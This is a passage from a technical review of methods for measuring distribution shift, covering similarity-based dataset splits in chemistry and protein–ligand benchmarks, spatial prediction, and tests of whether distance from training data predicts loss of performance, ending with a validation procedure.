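Reimer and colleagues prefer average similarity to model performance as a measure of a split's difficulty, because judging difficulty by performance is circular. However, average similarity can miss important differences between splits. In three datasets, it did not differ significantly between the random and UMAP splits, but in two of them the neural network Chemprop did significantly worse on the UMAP splits. Its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.77 for predicting whether a molecule can enter the brain, and its error rose from 0.53 to 0.63 for predicting how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. Most pairs of molecules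 in a dataset are unrelated, so the average may hardly change when test molecules lose their few close matches. A different balance of labels could also have contributed to the worse performance. Evaluators should therefore report how similar each test item is to its nearest training item, and do the same for a random split.

### Strict limits and deployment weights

SPECTRA keeps the definition of "similar" fixed and varies how many similar pairs it allows between the training and test sets. *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain* (Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) instead allows no similar pairs and varies how similar two molecules must be to count. At a threshold of 0.4, for example, no test molecule has a similarity above 0.4 to any training molecule.

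To make each split, they draw an edge between every two molecules whose similarity is above the threshold, then find the connected components, which are groups of molecules linked by chains of edges. No edge runs between two components, so each component can go entirely into the training set or the test set. The algorithm adds components to the test set, smallest first, until it holds at least 18.5% of the data. The rest becomes the training set, so unlike SPECTRA, this method deletes no molecules.

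Chains of similar molecules limit how low the similarity threshold can go. If molecule A is similar to B and B to C, all three must stay together even if A and C have little in common. At a low threshold, one component may contain nearly the whole dataset, leaving too few molecules for a test set. Starting with the smallest components also fills the test set with isolated molecules, which may be unusual in other ways.

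Training and testing a model at each threshold gives a curve, and Fernández-Díaz and colleagues average it with weights from the intended deployment. For each deployment molecule, the evaluator finds the highest similarity to any molecule in the original dataset. The weight of each threshold is the share of deployment molecules in the corresponding range. The resulting score, AU-GOOD, estimates average performance in deployment. Suppose two models have these scores at three thresholds:

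| Model | Least similar | Middle | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

If 70% of deployment molecules are in the least similar range, 20% in the middle and 10% in the most similar, the weighted scores are

A: 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.58  
B: 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.67,

so B is the better choice. With the weights reversed, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.73. The deployment molecules need no labels, and the evaluator can reuse the curves for another deployment by changing only the weights.

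In one experiment, four models predicted which molecules cause mutations, and the deployment data was a library of known drugs. A nearest-neighbour model tended to do worse than the others when similarity to the training data was low and better when it was high. Because most of the drugs resembled molecules in the dataset, the nearest-neighbour model came second overall with a score of 0.89, just behind a random forest with 0.90.

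The weighting assumes that a deployment molecule is about as hard to predict as a test molecule from the same point on the curve. This assumption could fail because the threshold is only an upper limit. A test set made at 0.9 can include molecules whose nearest training neighbour has a similarity of 0.3, so the curve may underestimate performance on deployment molecules with a similarity close to 0.9. The assumption could also fail if the deployment laboratory measures the property differently, which is a conditional shift that similarity between molecules cannot detect. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not check their estimates against measured performance in deployment.

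### Choosing a similarity function

Two molecules may be similar by one function and different by another. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues propose two criteria for choosing among functions:

- Dynamic range is the difference between the highest and lowest thresholds that leave a large enough test set. A wide range gives more points on the curve, which makes noise less of a problem.
- Monotonicity is the Spearman rank correlation between threshold and performance. It is 1 if performance always rises as the threshold allows more similar molecules.

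They advise starting with the functions that have the widest range and choosing the one with the highest monotonicity. The table shows their choices for six datasets. MAPc is a detailed molecular fingerprint, Molformer compares molecules by the internal features of a chemical language model, and the Lipinski function compares six simple counts, such as the number of rings.

| Predicted property | Chosen function | Dynamic range | Monotonicity |
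|---|---|---|---|
| Causing mutations | MAPc | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Liver injury | MAPc | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Acute toxicity | MAPc | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Passage through a cell layer | Molformer | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Half-life in the body | Lipinski | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Passage through an artificial membrane | Molformer | 0.80 | 0.13 |

No function was best for every dataset. Choosing one also takes judgement, because a function can do well on one criterion and poorly on another. For mutations, Molformer had a range of 0.85, wider than MAPc's, but a monotonicity of only 0.24. For half-life, another function had a monotonicity of 0.80 but a range of only 0.25.

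If an evaluator tries many distance functions and keeps one that makes performance fall with distance, the falling curve is not independent evidence that distance matters, because the function was chosen to produce that curve.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues considered 15 functions. If each gave 13 thresholds and performance were unrelated to the thresholds, the Spearman correlation for one function would have a standard deviation of about 0.29, and the highest of 15 independent correlations would typically be about 0.5. Some of the functions are nearly equivalent, which lowers this figure, but neighbouring thresholds often share test molecules, which raises it. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.94 for acute toxicity but could easily explain the 0.46 for half-life.

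The defence of the monotonicity criterion is that it tests whether performance depends on similarity, which the weighting requires. But a flat curve can mean that the similarity function is unsuitable or that the model generalises well. If a model did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar molecules, its performance would show no consistent trend with any function, and the criterion would reject every function. Treating a rising SPECTRA curve as a sign of a missing property carries a similar risk, because the evaluator may keep changing the property until the curve falls.

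The membrane dataset shows how hard the two explanations can be to separate. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues excluded it from their comparison of models because no similarity function gave a reasonably monotonic curve. They had good reason to distrust the curves, since only 295 of about 2,000 molecules were negative and most of the test sets contained around two thirds of those. But excluding datasets where similarity fails to predict performance makes similarity look more reliable in those that remain.

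Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing the function on one part of the data and drawing the curve on another. They can also choose it without any model, by checking whether molecules the function rates as similar have similar measured properties. If they choose by monotonicity, they should use models that are not in the comparison and show the curves for the rejected functions too.

### What else changes along the curve

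SPECTRA and AU-GOOD both train a new model at every point on their curves, so they evaluate a training method rather than a finished model. The curves can help a chemist decide which kind of model to train for a new class of molecules, but they don't show a buyer how far from its training data a particular product still works. Retraining also means that the model changes along with the similarity from one point to the next.

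SPECTRA deletes more samples to reach lower overlap, so the training set shrinks as overlap falls. Reimer and colleagues call this a considerable drawback. In some of their datasets, the method ran out of molecules before s reached 1. A fall in performance could therefore be partly due to the smaller training set. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can train another model at each value of s on a random split of the same size. Suppose performance drops by 20 points when SPECTRA leaves 400 training molecules. If it drops by 8 points with a random split of 400 training molecules, the remaining 12 points are a better estimate of the effect of similarity.

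The share of each label can also change across splits. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues recommend metrics that are insensitive to this, such as the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a correlation between predicted and correct classes. But MCC still varies somewhat with the label shares. A classifier that gets 90% of positives and 90% of negatives right has an MCC of 0.80 when half the samples are positive and 0.62 when a tenth are. AUROC does not change with the label shares as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Keeping the label shares equal across splits also helps, where the groups of similar molecules make this possible.

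A split can combine several shifts at once. *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction* (2026) studied PROTACs, molecules that cause a cell to destroy a chosen target protein. It limited the Tanimoto similarity between training and test molecules to various levels. The AUROC was 0.902 on a random split, almost the same as the 0.898 at a similarity limit of 0.95. It was 0.668 on a split that held out whole target proteins, lower than at any similarity limit, even 0.5. In that split, both the test molecules and their target proteins were less familiar. A split can therefore be placed on a similarity curve only if the similarity measure captures every important difference between the training and test data.

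The curve could not continue to much lower limits because hardly any test molecules had a similarity below 0.4 to all the training molecules. Each test fold usually contained between zero and four such molecules, and they often all had the same label, which makes AUROC undefined.

Finally, unfamiliar items may be harder for reasons other than their unfamiliarity. An isolated molecule may be large or difficult to measure, and a model might do badly on it even after training on similar ones. Mayilvahanan and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of CLIP by keeping the test drawings the same and removing similar images from the training data. This requires retraining, so someone evaluating a finished model needs another way to check how hard the items are.

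### Grouping test items for a finished model

An evaluator can test an already trained model on items that became available after its training data cutoff, grouped by their similarity to that data. BLOPIG's *Estimating the Generalisability of Machine Learning Models in Drug Discovery* recommends this when retraining is impractical, and otherwise recommends a test set separated as much as possible from the training data.

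Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four finished models in this way. The models predict how a small molecule, the ligand, sits in a pocket of a protein. The benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 structures released after the models' shared training cutoff of 30 September 2021. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand's atoms were on average within 2 ångströms of their true positions and the ligand's contacts with the protein were accurate.

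The similarity score runs from 0 to 100. It is the product of how much of the binding pocket a training structure shares and how closely its ligand matches in shape, position and chemical features, so a training structure counts as similar only if its pocket, its ligand and the ligand's pose are all similar. All four models, including AlphaFold 3, succeeded much less often as this score fell. IPT's *Co-Folding Models* puts the success rate for the most unfamiliar poses at about 20%. Walters's *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For* describes similar difficulties in two other models, Pearl and OpenFold3 preview.

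To check whether the unfamiliar structures were harder in themselves, Škrinjar and colleagues ran a conventional docking program, which places the ligand by physical rules, and gave it the correct protein shape and pocket location. Its success rate was about the same at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar ligands were no harder to place physically. The shapes of the unfamiliar pockets may still have been harder to predict, which this test could not detect because the program was given the correct shapes.

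Ligand size also did not explain the decline, which remained when the team kept only one structure from each cluster of similar ones. Some of the successes at low similarity involved ligands with more than 100 very similar ligands in the training data, usually in other proteins. Without those cases, the decline was closer to a straight line. Similarity to the nearest structure therefore doesn't capture the benefit of having many partly relevant training examples.

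The group least similar to the training data is also the smallest. After removing the common ligands, Polaris' *Runs N' Poses* lists 76 structures with a similarity below 20 and 477 with a similarity of at least 80. With only 76 structures, a success rate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points, even if every structure is independent. Reviewers of the 2025 preprint, *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, also noted that the developers of AlphaFold 3 used structures from after the training cutoff to choose the final version of the model, and that some of those structures may be in the benchmark.

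Structures released after the training cutoff can still be similar to the training data. About 75% of the ligands in the benchmark had a similarity above 50 to the training data. In PoseBusters, an older test set, 87% of structures did, which helps explain why the models do so well on it.

A simpler similarity function would have hidden much of the decline. Even for test structures with a similarity between 30 and 40, the nearest training structure shared, on average, more than 60% of the protein sequence and 80% of the pocket. These cases would look familiar if judged by protein sequence alone, even though the ligand sat in the pocket in a new way.

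Ligand similarity alone is also not enough to measure distance from the training data. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, three models often predicted ligand positions accurately even when the ligands were unlike those in the training data. The models put 90% to 92% of the ligands in the right area of the pocket, compared with 80% for a conventional docking program. All the ligands bind to the same enzyme, so testing a new ligand does not necessarily test a new pocket.

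Measuring how similar the test structures are to each model's own training data can also show why a newer model does better. Boltz-2 was trained on two more years of structures than its predecessor, Boltz-1, so more of the test structures resembled its training data. But at the same similarity to their own training data, the two models had about the same success rate, so the extra data brought no clear improvement on structures unlike those in training. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is more accurate on a particular set of proteins should still compare them on the same structures.

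### Distances on a map

Environmental scientists measure soil, vegetation or air quality at a limited number of places, then use a model to predict values for the rest of the map from variables known everywhere, such as temperature and rainfall. Geographic distance alone can be misleading because a mountain top may be close to a measured valley but have a very different climate, while a distant valley may have almost the same climate.

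Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, therefore measure distance in the predictor variables. They divide each variable by its standard deviation and multiply it by its importance in the model. For each new place, they find the distance d to the nearest training point and divide it by the average distance d̄ between all pairs of training points:

DI = d / d̄.

In their example, d is 2.46 and d̄ is 2.29, so this dissimilarity index is 1.07. The new place is slightly further from its nearest training point than two training points typically are from each other.

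They use the index to define an area of applicability, where the model's average error should match the error measured in cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the training points into folds and predicts each fold with a model trained on the others. They therefore calculate each training point's index using the nearest point in a different fold. The area excludes any place whose index is above the 95th percentile of these training values.

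They chose the 95% limit using 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, each with 25 to 100 sampled places and a random forest as the model. Inside the area, the prediction error differed from the cross-validation error by 0.002 on average, while outside it the error was considerably higher. The simulations were a favourable case, however, because the mapped quantity depended on the climate variables in the same way everywhere. On a real map, two places with the same climate may differ in the mapped quantity because of something the model does not include, such as past farming.

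The edge of this area is set without a performance requirement, so it is not a tolerated distance. If the cross-validation error is too large for the application, the whole map may be unusable even where the index is low. The index also depends on the model through the importance weights, so a place may be inside the area for one model and outside it for another.

Another approach changes the cross-validation so that it tests the model at the distances from the samples at which it will predict for the map. Suppose the sampled places are in clusters and typically 2 km from their nearest neighbour, but most of the map is about 30 km from the nearest sample. Random cross-validation would mostly measure the error at 2 km. Nearest-neighbour distance matching leaves nearby points out of the training data until the distances from held-out points to their nearest training points are distributed roughly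 like those from places on the map to their nearest samples. The R software described in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) includes this method, a k-fold version of it, and the area of applicability. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) instead weights the cross-validation results towards the places on the map, much as AU-GOOD uses weights from the deployment data.

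Distance matching estimates the error for one map. To get a curve of error against distance, an evaluator can leave out all training points within 5 km of each held-out place, then within 10, 20 and 40 km. Each step also shrinks the training set, so the evaluator needs to compare the results with those from random training sets of equal size, as with a SPECTRA curve.

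## Checking whether distance predicts loss of performance

A distance axis for natural shifts is useful only if models tend to do worse on test sets that are further away. No distance guarantees this, because a distance measures how much the data changed, and a large change does not always lead a model to make more mistakes. An evaluator should therefore use labelled test sets to check whether a distance predicts loss of performance before relying on it for unlabelled data.

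### Large harmless shifts and small harmful ones

Suppose a hospital installs a new record system, and patient ID numbers that were always below 100,000 now start at 900,000. A classifier that uses the ID number can separate old records from new ones perfectly, so the total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum. A diagnostic model that does not use the ID number is exactly as accurate as before.

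Suppose a model predicts which of two drugs a doctor will prescribe, and new guidelines swap the two drugs. The same kinds of patients arrive, so every distance computed from their records is zero. But every correct answer is now reversed, so a model that was 95% accurate becomes 5% accurate.

Even when labels stay the same, two shifts of equal size can raise a model's error rate by very different amounts. Let M, the model's mistake region, be the set of inputs it gets wrong. The error rate is the probability of M, so a shift from P to Q changes it by Q(M) − P(M). Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *When to Trust a PFN* to explain why measures based on inputs alone cannot reliably separate harmful shifts from harmless ones.

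For example, suppose a model errs on 10% of its training distribution. If 40% of the probability moves between inputs that the model gets right, the total variation distance is 0.4 and the error stays at 10%. If 5% of the probability moves from inputs it gets right to inputs it gets wrong, the total variation distance is 0.05, but the error rises to 15%.

### The classical bound

Distance does limit how much harm a shift can do. Let e_P(x) be the chance that the model's answer for input x is wrong by the training distribution's labels, and e_Q(x) the chance that it is wrong by the test distribution's labels. The change in error is then

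err_Q − err_P = ∫ (q(x) − p(x)) e_P(x) dx + ∫ q(x) (e_Q(x) − e_P(x)) dx.

The first integral is the effect of input shift and the second is the effect of conditional shift. Because e_P(x) is between 0 and 1, the first integral cannot exceed the total variation between the two input distributions. This gives the bound

err_Q ≤ err_P + TV(P, Q) + C,

where C is the average size of the difference between e_Q and e_P on the test inputs.

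The bound is usually far above the real error. In the earlier hospital example, outpatients rise from 50% to 90% of patients, which is a total variation of 0.4. The bound allows the error to rise from 12.5% to 52.5%, but the error falls to 6.5%. For the public X-ray datasets that a classifier could tell apart almost perfectly, the total variation is close to 1, so the bound allows almost any error.

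The best-known version comes from *A theory of learning from different domains*, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. It applies to every model h in a chosen class:

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + D + λ.

D is the largest difference, across all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on the training inputs and how often they disagree on the test inputs. λ is the lowest total error, training plus test, that a single model in the class can achieve. In the drug example, D is 0 but λ is 1, because every answer that is right under the old guidelines is wrong under the new ones.

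This version of the bound replaces total variation with a quantity that depends on the models, but the bound is still a poor predictor. D comes from the worst pair of models in the class, which may have little to do with the model under test. If the class contains large neural networks, some pair will often disagree on nearly all of one dataset and almost none of the other, which puts D close to 1. Calculating λ requires test labels. Since D and λ cannot be negative, the bound never predicts that a model will do better on new data, though this sometimes happens.

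### An early test on ImageNet

In 2021, Guillory and colleagues tested whether distances could predict accuracy on images without labels. For 12 classifiers trained on ImageNet, they measured the distance, in each classifier's features, between ImageNet's test images and copies altered by 11 corruptions, such as noise, fog and JPEG compression. They fitted a straight line for each classifier that predicts the drop in accuracy from the distance. They then used these lines to predict the drop on shifts they had not used in the fitting.

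The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy, in percentage points. The natural shifts are three versions of ImageNetV2, a set of video frames, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. The new corruptions are five kinds of blur and three other changes.

| Method | Natural shifts | New corruptions | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no drop | 23.4 | 32.8 | 86.5 |
| Proxy A-distance | 33.5 | 5.2 | 110.9 |
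| Fréchet distance | 11.3 | 3.8 | 71.3 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 10.4 | 4.9 | 73.8 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 7.5 | 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.8 |

The distances predicted performance loss well on new corruptions, where the Fréchet distance was as good as the best method. On natural shifts, the Fréchet distance's error was three times as large, and the proxy A-distance did worse than assuming no drop in performance. Average confidence, which uses neither a distance nor a fitted line, beat all the distances on natural shifts. An evaluator who had tested the distances only on corruptions would have concluded that they all worked.

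A distance can correlate with the drop in accuracy and still predict it poorly. Across the classifiers and natural shifts, classifier-based measures such as the proxy A-distance correlated with the drop better than the Fréchet distance or maximum mean discrepancy did. But they gave the worst predictions, because the relation between distance and accuracy that held for corruptions did not hold for natural shifts.

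All the methods failed on ImageNet-A, whose photographs were chosen because a network had misclassified them. (An error above 100 points is possible because a straight line can predict an accuracy above 100% or below zero.)

Three of the six natural test sets are versions of the same dataset, so the comparison covers only about four separate shifts. The maximum mean discrepancy in this experiment compares only the average features of the two datasets, so it cannot detect a change in how spread out the features are. The ranking of methods also depends on which shifts the lines are fitted on. When Guillory and colleagues fitted them on natural shifts and predicted accuracy on the two groups of corruptions, the Fréchet distance had errors of 5.6 and 4.5 points, and difference of confidences had errors of 7.0 and 9.6 points.

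### What difference of confidences measures

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to the class it chooses. The difference of confidences is the classifier's average confidence on the familiar test set minus its average confidence on the new one.

Suppose a classifier has 76% accuracy and an average confidence of 80% on familiar images, and its average confidence on new images is 60%. Average confidence alone predicts an accuracy of 60% on the new images. But the classifier was 4 points overconfident on familiar images. If it is equally overconfident on the new ones, its accuracy will be its original accuracy minus the drop in confidence, or 76 − (80 − 60) = 56%. Predictions made this way had an average error of 7.2 points on the natural shifts.

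Overconfidence often grows under shift, and a fitted line can partly correct for it. If accuracy on other shifts fell by 1.2 points for every point of lost confidence, the prediction becomes 76 − 1.2 × 20 = 52%. Fitting the line reduced the prediction error on natural shifts to 5.0 points. It helped least for classifiers whose training included AugMix, which alters images in varied ways, and it made predictions worse for one classifier that combined AugMix with DeepAugment. One likely reason is that training had made these classifiers robust to changes like those used to fit the line.

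Difference of confidences is computed from one model's outputs, so it is not a distance between datasets. Like a distance in a model's own features, it cannot serve as a shared horizontal axis for comparing models. Its value also changes if a developer divides all the model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, even though every prediction stays the same. It is more useful as a rival method for estimating accuracy. If it predicts accuracy better than a distance does, the evaluator should not use the distance for that purpose.

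Like input distances, it also misses shifts that leave the inputs unchanged. In the drug example, the patients are the same before and after the guidelines change, so the model's confidence is the same too.

### Newer evidence from other fields

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that performance falls with distance, but most vary only one kind of shift. Some of the strongest correlations come from models that predict whether an immune receptor will bind to a target. Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested five T-cell receptor models on 783 epitopes, the fragments these receptors recognise, and five B-cell receptor models on 80 variants of viral proteins. They measured performance by average precision, which is high when a model ranks true binders first. In cross-validation, the correlation of average precision with distance was between −0.80 and −0.92 for every model.

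This result depends on a distance built for the task. It combines sequence differences in the target and in both chains of the receptor, and gives more weight to the sequences whose differences are most informative in the training data. For T-cell receptors, the average strength of the correlation was 0.87 with this distance, compared with 0.43 for a simple edit distance on one chain. An earlier benchmark of 50 models found almost no correlation between performance and average edit distance.

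The correlation also depends on the performance metric. For the B-cell models, the average correlation between distance and AUROC had a magnitude of only 0.28 to 0.58, partly because their AUROC hardly varied. Zheng and colleagues also used distance to predict performance in five published studies. The average error for AUROC was 0.031, barely better than the 0.033 of PAPE, an existing method that reweights familiar data to resemble the new data. The improvement was larger for average precision, with an error of 0.087 compared with 0.105 for PAPE. The predictions require labelled data at the same distances as the new data, with at least 30 samples in each range of distances.

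The relation between distance and loss of performance is weaker for climate emulators, which replace slow parts of a climate simulation. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trained 336 emulators, each on one season in one region, and tested each on the other three seasons. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so they measured loss of performance as a ratio of errors. For example, they divided a winter-trained emulator's error on summer data by the error of a summer-trained emulator on the same data.

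Within each of the four regions, the rank correlation between energy distance and this ratio was between 0.26 and 0.46. Among emulators trained on September to November, it was 0.11, which could be due to chance. The experiment produced 1,008 results but only 24 distinct distances, because the four seasons form six pairs in each region. Significance tests that treat results at the same distance as independent make the evidence look stronger than it is.

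Some results also went against the trend. Emulators trained on data from December to February predicted radiation better in spring than in autumn, although spring was further from the training data by energy distance. In the northern hemisphere, early spring is still cold and dry like winter, and the amount of heat radiation reaching the ground depends mainly on temperature and humidity. Energy distance averages over all the inputs, so it did not reflect the similarity in these two.

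The same team tested whether results for one kind of shift carry over to another. They trained up to 200 small networks to predict rainfall. In three of four regions, networks that did better on a new season also tended to do better when trained on 1979–1988 and tested on 2019–2025. This result supports using seasons to compare models for a changing climate, but it does not show that equal energy distances cause equal losses of performance under the two kinds of shift.

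The traffic study by Tonguz and Taschin shows how the effect of a second change can be mistaken for the effect of distance. They trained an agent to control the lights at one junction in Utah on traffic from 7 to 8 a.m., then tested it on three other hours of the same day. Average travel time was 74 seconds in the training hour and 221, 315 and 635 seconds in the hours at distances of 0.032, 0.067 and 0.069 from it. Travel time increases with distance, but three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The hours at 0.067 and 0.069 are almost equally far from the training hour, yet travel time was twice as long at 0.069. The number of vehicles also differed between the hours, which may explain some of the differences in travel time.

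Tonguz and Taschin simulated 91 combinations of distance and traffic volume to separate the effects of the two. On average, travel time rose by 42% for each additional 0.02 of distance and by 76% for each additional 500 vehicles, so distance had an effect of its own. They suggest that a city could stop using the agent when the distance reaches 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles. Such a rule would also need a limit on volume, because the distance measures only how vehicles divide among the traffic movements and stays at zero when only the total volume changes.

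The most varied set of shifts comes from TableShift, a benchmark of tabular datasets. In *TABMF*, Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026) used nine of its tasks, covering subjects such as credit, hypertension and unemployment. They trained an encoder that turns a whole labelled dataset into one list of numbers, then measured the distance between the lists for the familiar and shifted test data. The average drop in accuracy ranged from 1.9 to 35.2 percentage points, and its rank correlation with distance was 0.93.

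The correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only nine tasks, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.99. The best encoder without the new training had a correlation of 0.85, with an interval of 0.31 to 0.98, so the data cannot show which encoder is better, and Kamel and colleagues do not claim that they do. Another encoder had a correlation of −0.15, so the choice of representation matters. The new encoder also uses the labels of the shifted data, and an evaluator who has those labels can measure accuracy directly. The method is therefore a way to describe how severe a known shift is rather than to predict accuracy on unlabelled data.

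### When the further hospital is the safer one

Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found a clear case where distance did not predict loss of performance. They tested a trained tumour-detection model on tissue images from Camelyon17. The reference images came from three hospitals that use the same scanner, and the shifted images came from two others with different scanners.

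They used several distances, including the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the reference data. By this measure, one hospital was about 130 times as far from the reference data as a random sample of those data, and the other about 270 times. The model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the nearer hospital but rose slightly at the further one, so no threshold on this distance could accept the hospital where the model worked and reject the one where it failed. Maximum mean discrepancy and the Wasserstein distance did not help, because both hospitals' distances were about 25 times the baseline.

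The model's confidence changed in the right direction at both hospitals. Guan and Zhou measured how far each predicted tumour probability was from 0.5, doubled it and averaged the results. This index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where the model failed and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. But two hospitals are too few to establish a rule, and the 20 batches of images drawn from each are not 20 separate tests. The size of the change was a poor guide to the loss of performance. Where AUROC fell by 0.25, average confidence fell by only about 3 percentage points, since the index changes twice as much as average confidence.

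### Alarms on harmless shifts

Some monitoring systems raise an alarm when new data are far from the training data. Nguyen and colleagues tested such alarms with TabPFN and TabICL, two models for tabular data that make predictions from labelled examples in their input without retraining. They used 14 datasets and called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven harmless ones. They set each alarm to go off for 5% of unshifted batches.

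The table shows how often the harmless shifts set off two alarms, one based on maximum mean discrepancy and the other the team's method, CALD, applied to TabICL.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Maximum mean discrepancy | CALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | +9.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Diabetes readmission | +2.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon reviews | −1.5 | 34% | 13% |
| Credit default | −2.8 | 100% | 24% |
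| Folktables income | −3.1 | 100% | 58% |
| Bank marketing | −4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA | −4.5 | 46% | 3% |

The alarm based on maximum mean discrepancy flagged 68% to 100% of the batches from each harmful shift, but it also often went off when nothing was wrong. It flagged every batch in five of the seven datasets, including one where accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

CALD briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while staying correct on labelled familiar examples. Doing both is easier when the new batch is unlike the familiar data, so CALD raises an alarm if the retrained model fits the familiar examples unusually well. With TabICL, CALD caught at least 99% of batches from six of the seven harmful shifts and 71% from the other. The main results use learning rates chosen using known shifted data, which a deployed monitor would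 not have, but a fixed rate gave similar detection performance on average.

CALD still raised an alarm for every batch from two harmless shifts. A simulation with two classes of points shows why. Rotating the boundary between the classes harms the model, but sliding all the points along the boundary does not. CALD usually raised no alarm for a slide of 0.7 standard deviations, but it detected slides of 2.1 or more. Like a distance, it can respond to a large change in the inputs even when the change is harmless.

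### Splitting a drop into its causes

If a model does much worse than the distance suggested, labels from the new data can help explain why. In the earlier hospital example, the model errs on 5% of outpatients and 20% of intensive-care patients, which is 12.5% overall with equal numbers of each. At a new hospital, 80% of patients are in intensive care, and the model errs on 5% of outpatients and 25% of intensive-care patients, so its overall error rises by 8.5 points to 21%.

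With the new mix of patients and the old error rates, the error would be 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%. The change in the mix therefore accounts for 4.5 points, and the higher error rate in intensive care for the other 4. But the split depends on the order of the calculation. With the old mix and the new error rates, the error would be 15%, so the higher error rate would account for 2.5 points and the mix for 6.

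*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), compares the old and new error rates on inputs common to both datasets, which avoids choosing one of these two orders. The total change in error has three parts: moving from the training inputs to the common ones, changing the relation between input and label on the common inputs, and moving from the common inputs to the test inputs. The last part includes test inputs that are rare or absent in training.

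The error rate within a group can change even if diagnostic standards stay the same, because the new intensive-care patients may be sicker in ways the records do not show. Whether a change counts as input shift or conditional shift therefore depends on which variables the evaluator has.

An input distance could still be informative about conditional shift if the two tended to grow together. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) examined this in *Beyond Reweighting*, using large projects in which many sites repeated the same social-science studies. Recorded differences between participants did not fully explain why results differed between sites. But when the researchers put both kinds of shift on a standardised scale, the size of the input shift was often an upper limit on the size of the conditional shift.

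This result is encouraging, but it concerns estimates from experiments rather than the accuracy of prediction models. Their proposed explanation is that shifts between sites behave as if they were random. But a deliberate change, such as the new drug guidelines, can reverse the labels without changing the inputs.

### A validation procedure

Before using a distance to predict performance on unlabelled data, an evaluator can test it as follows.

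1. Collect labelled test sets that cover several kinds of shift, such as new scanners, new age groups and new countries, with several sets of each kind. Fix the distance and the representation before looking at the model's performance.
2. Hold out one whole kind of shift. Fit the relation between distance and performance on the other kinds, then predict performance on the held-out kind. Repeat this for each kind.
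3. Compare the prediction errors with those of simpler methods: assuming no drop, assuming the average drop from the other kinds of shift, and using difference of confidences.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between distance and loss of performance, with its uncertainty, for all the test sets together and within each kind of shift.
5. List the reversals, which are pairs of test sets where the model does better on the further one.

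Step 2 needs to hold out all the test sets that share a kind of shift, not just individual test sets. Suppose new scanners at distances 1, 2 and 3 reduce accuracy by 2, 4 and 6 points, while new age groups at the same distances reduce it by 10, 20 and 30. A line fitted to the scanners predicts a loss of 6 points for the furthest age group, which is 24 points too low. If the fit had included the other two age groups, the error would have been smaller.

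In step 3, predictions based on distance may beat the no-drop assumption only because shifts usually reduce performance. If they also beat the average drop, the distance can be used to distinguish mild shifts from severe ones.

For step 4, an approximate 95% interval for a rank correlation r from n independent test sets is

tanh( atanh(r) ± 1.96 √((1 + r²/2)/(n − 3)) ).

For a correlation of r = 0.6, the confidence interval is 0.17 to 0.84 with 20 test sets and 0.36 to 0.76 with 50. The sample size n is the number of separate shifts, so testing ten models on the same six hospitals still gives n = 6, as does dividing each hospital's images into 20 batches.

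The correlations within each kind of shift are necessary because the overall correlation can be misleading. For example, data from new scanners might all be close to the training data and lower performance by about 2 points, while data from new countries are all far from it and lower performance by about 15. The overall correlation would then be high, even though the distance may be useless for ranking the countries by loss of performance.

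Some reversals will be due to chance, so the evaluator should check whether the difference in performance is larger than its margin of error. A reversal may also occur because the nearer test set is harder for any model. If there are enough labels, the evaluator can train a second model on data from the same source as the nearer set, as Stanley-Clamp and colleagues did for each season. If that model does badly too, the set is probably just hard. If it does well, the distance probably doesn't reflect a change that affects the original model, and comparing the features one at a time may show what changed.

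Reversals matter most near the performance requirement. An evaluator who plans to approve a model for all data within some distance should apply that limit to each held-out kind of shift and count the test sets within it where the model misses the requirement. If there are any, the evaluator can lower the limit or use it only for the kinds of shift that had no such failures. In the pathology example, any limit that excludes the hospital where the model failed would also exclude the one where it succeeded, so the evaluator would have to test the model on labelled images from each new hospital.

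## Measuring shift for language models

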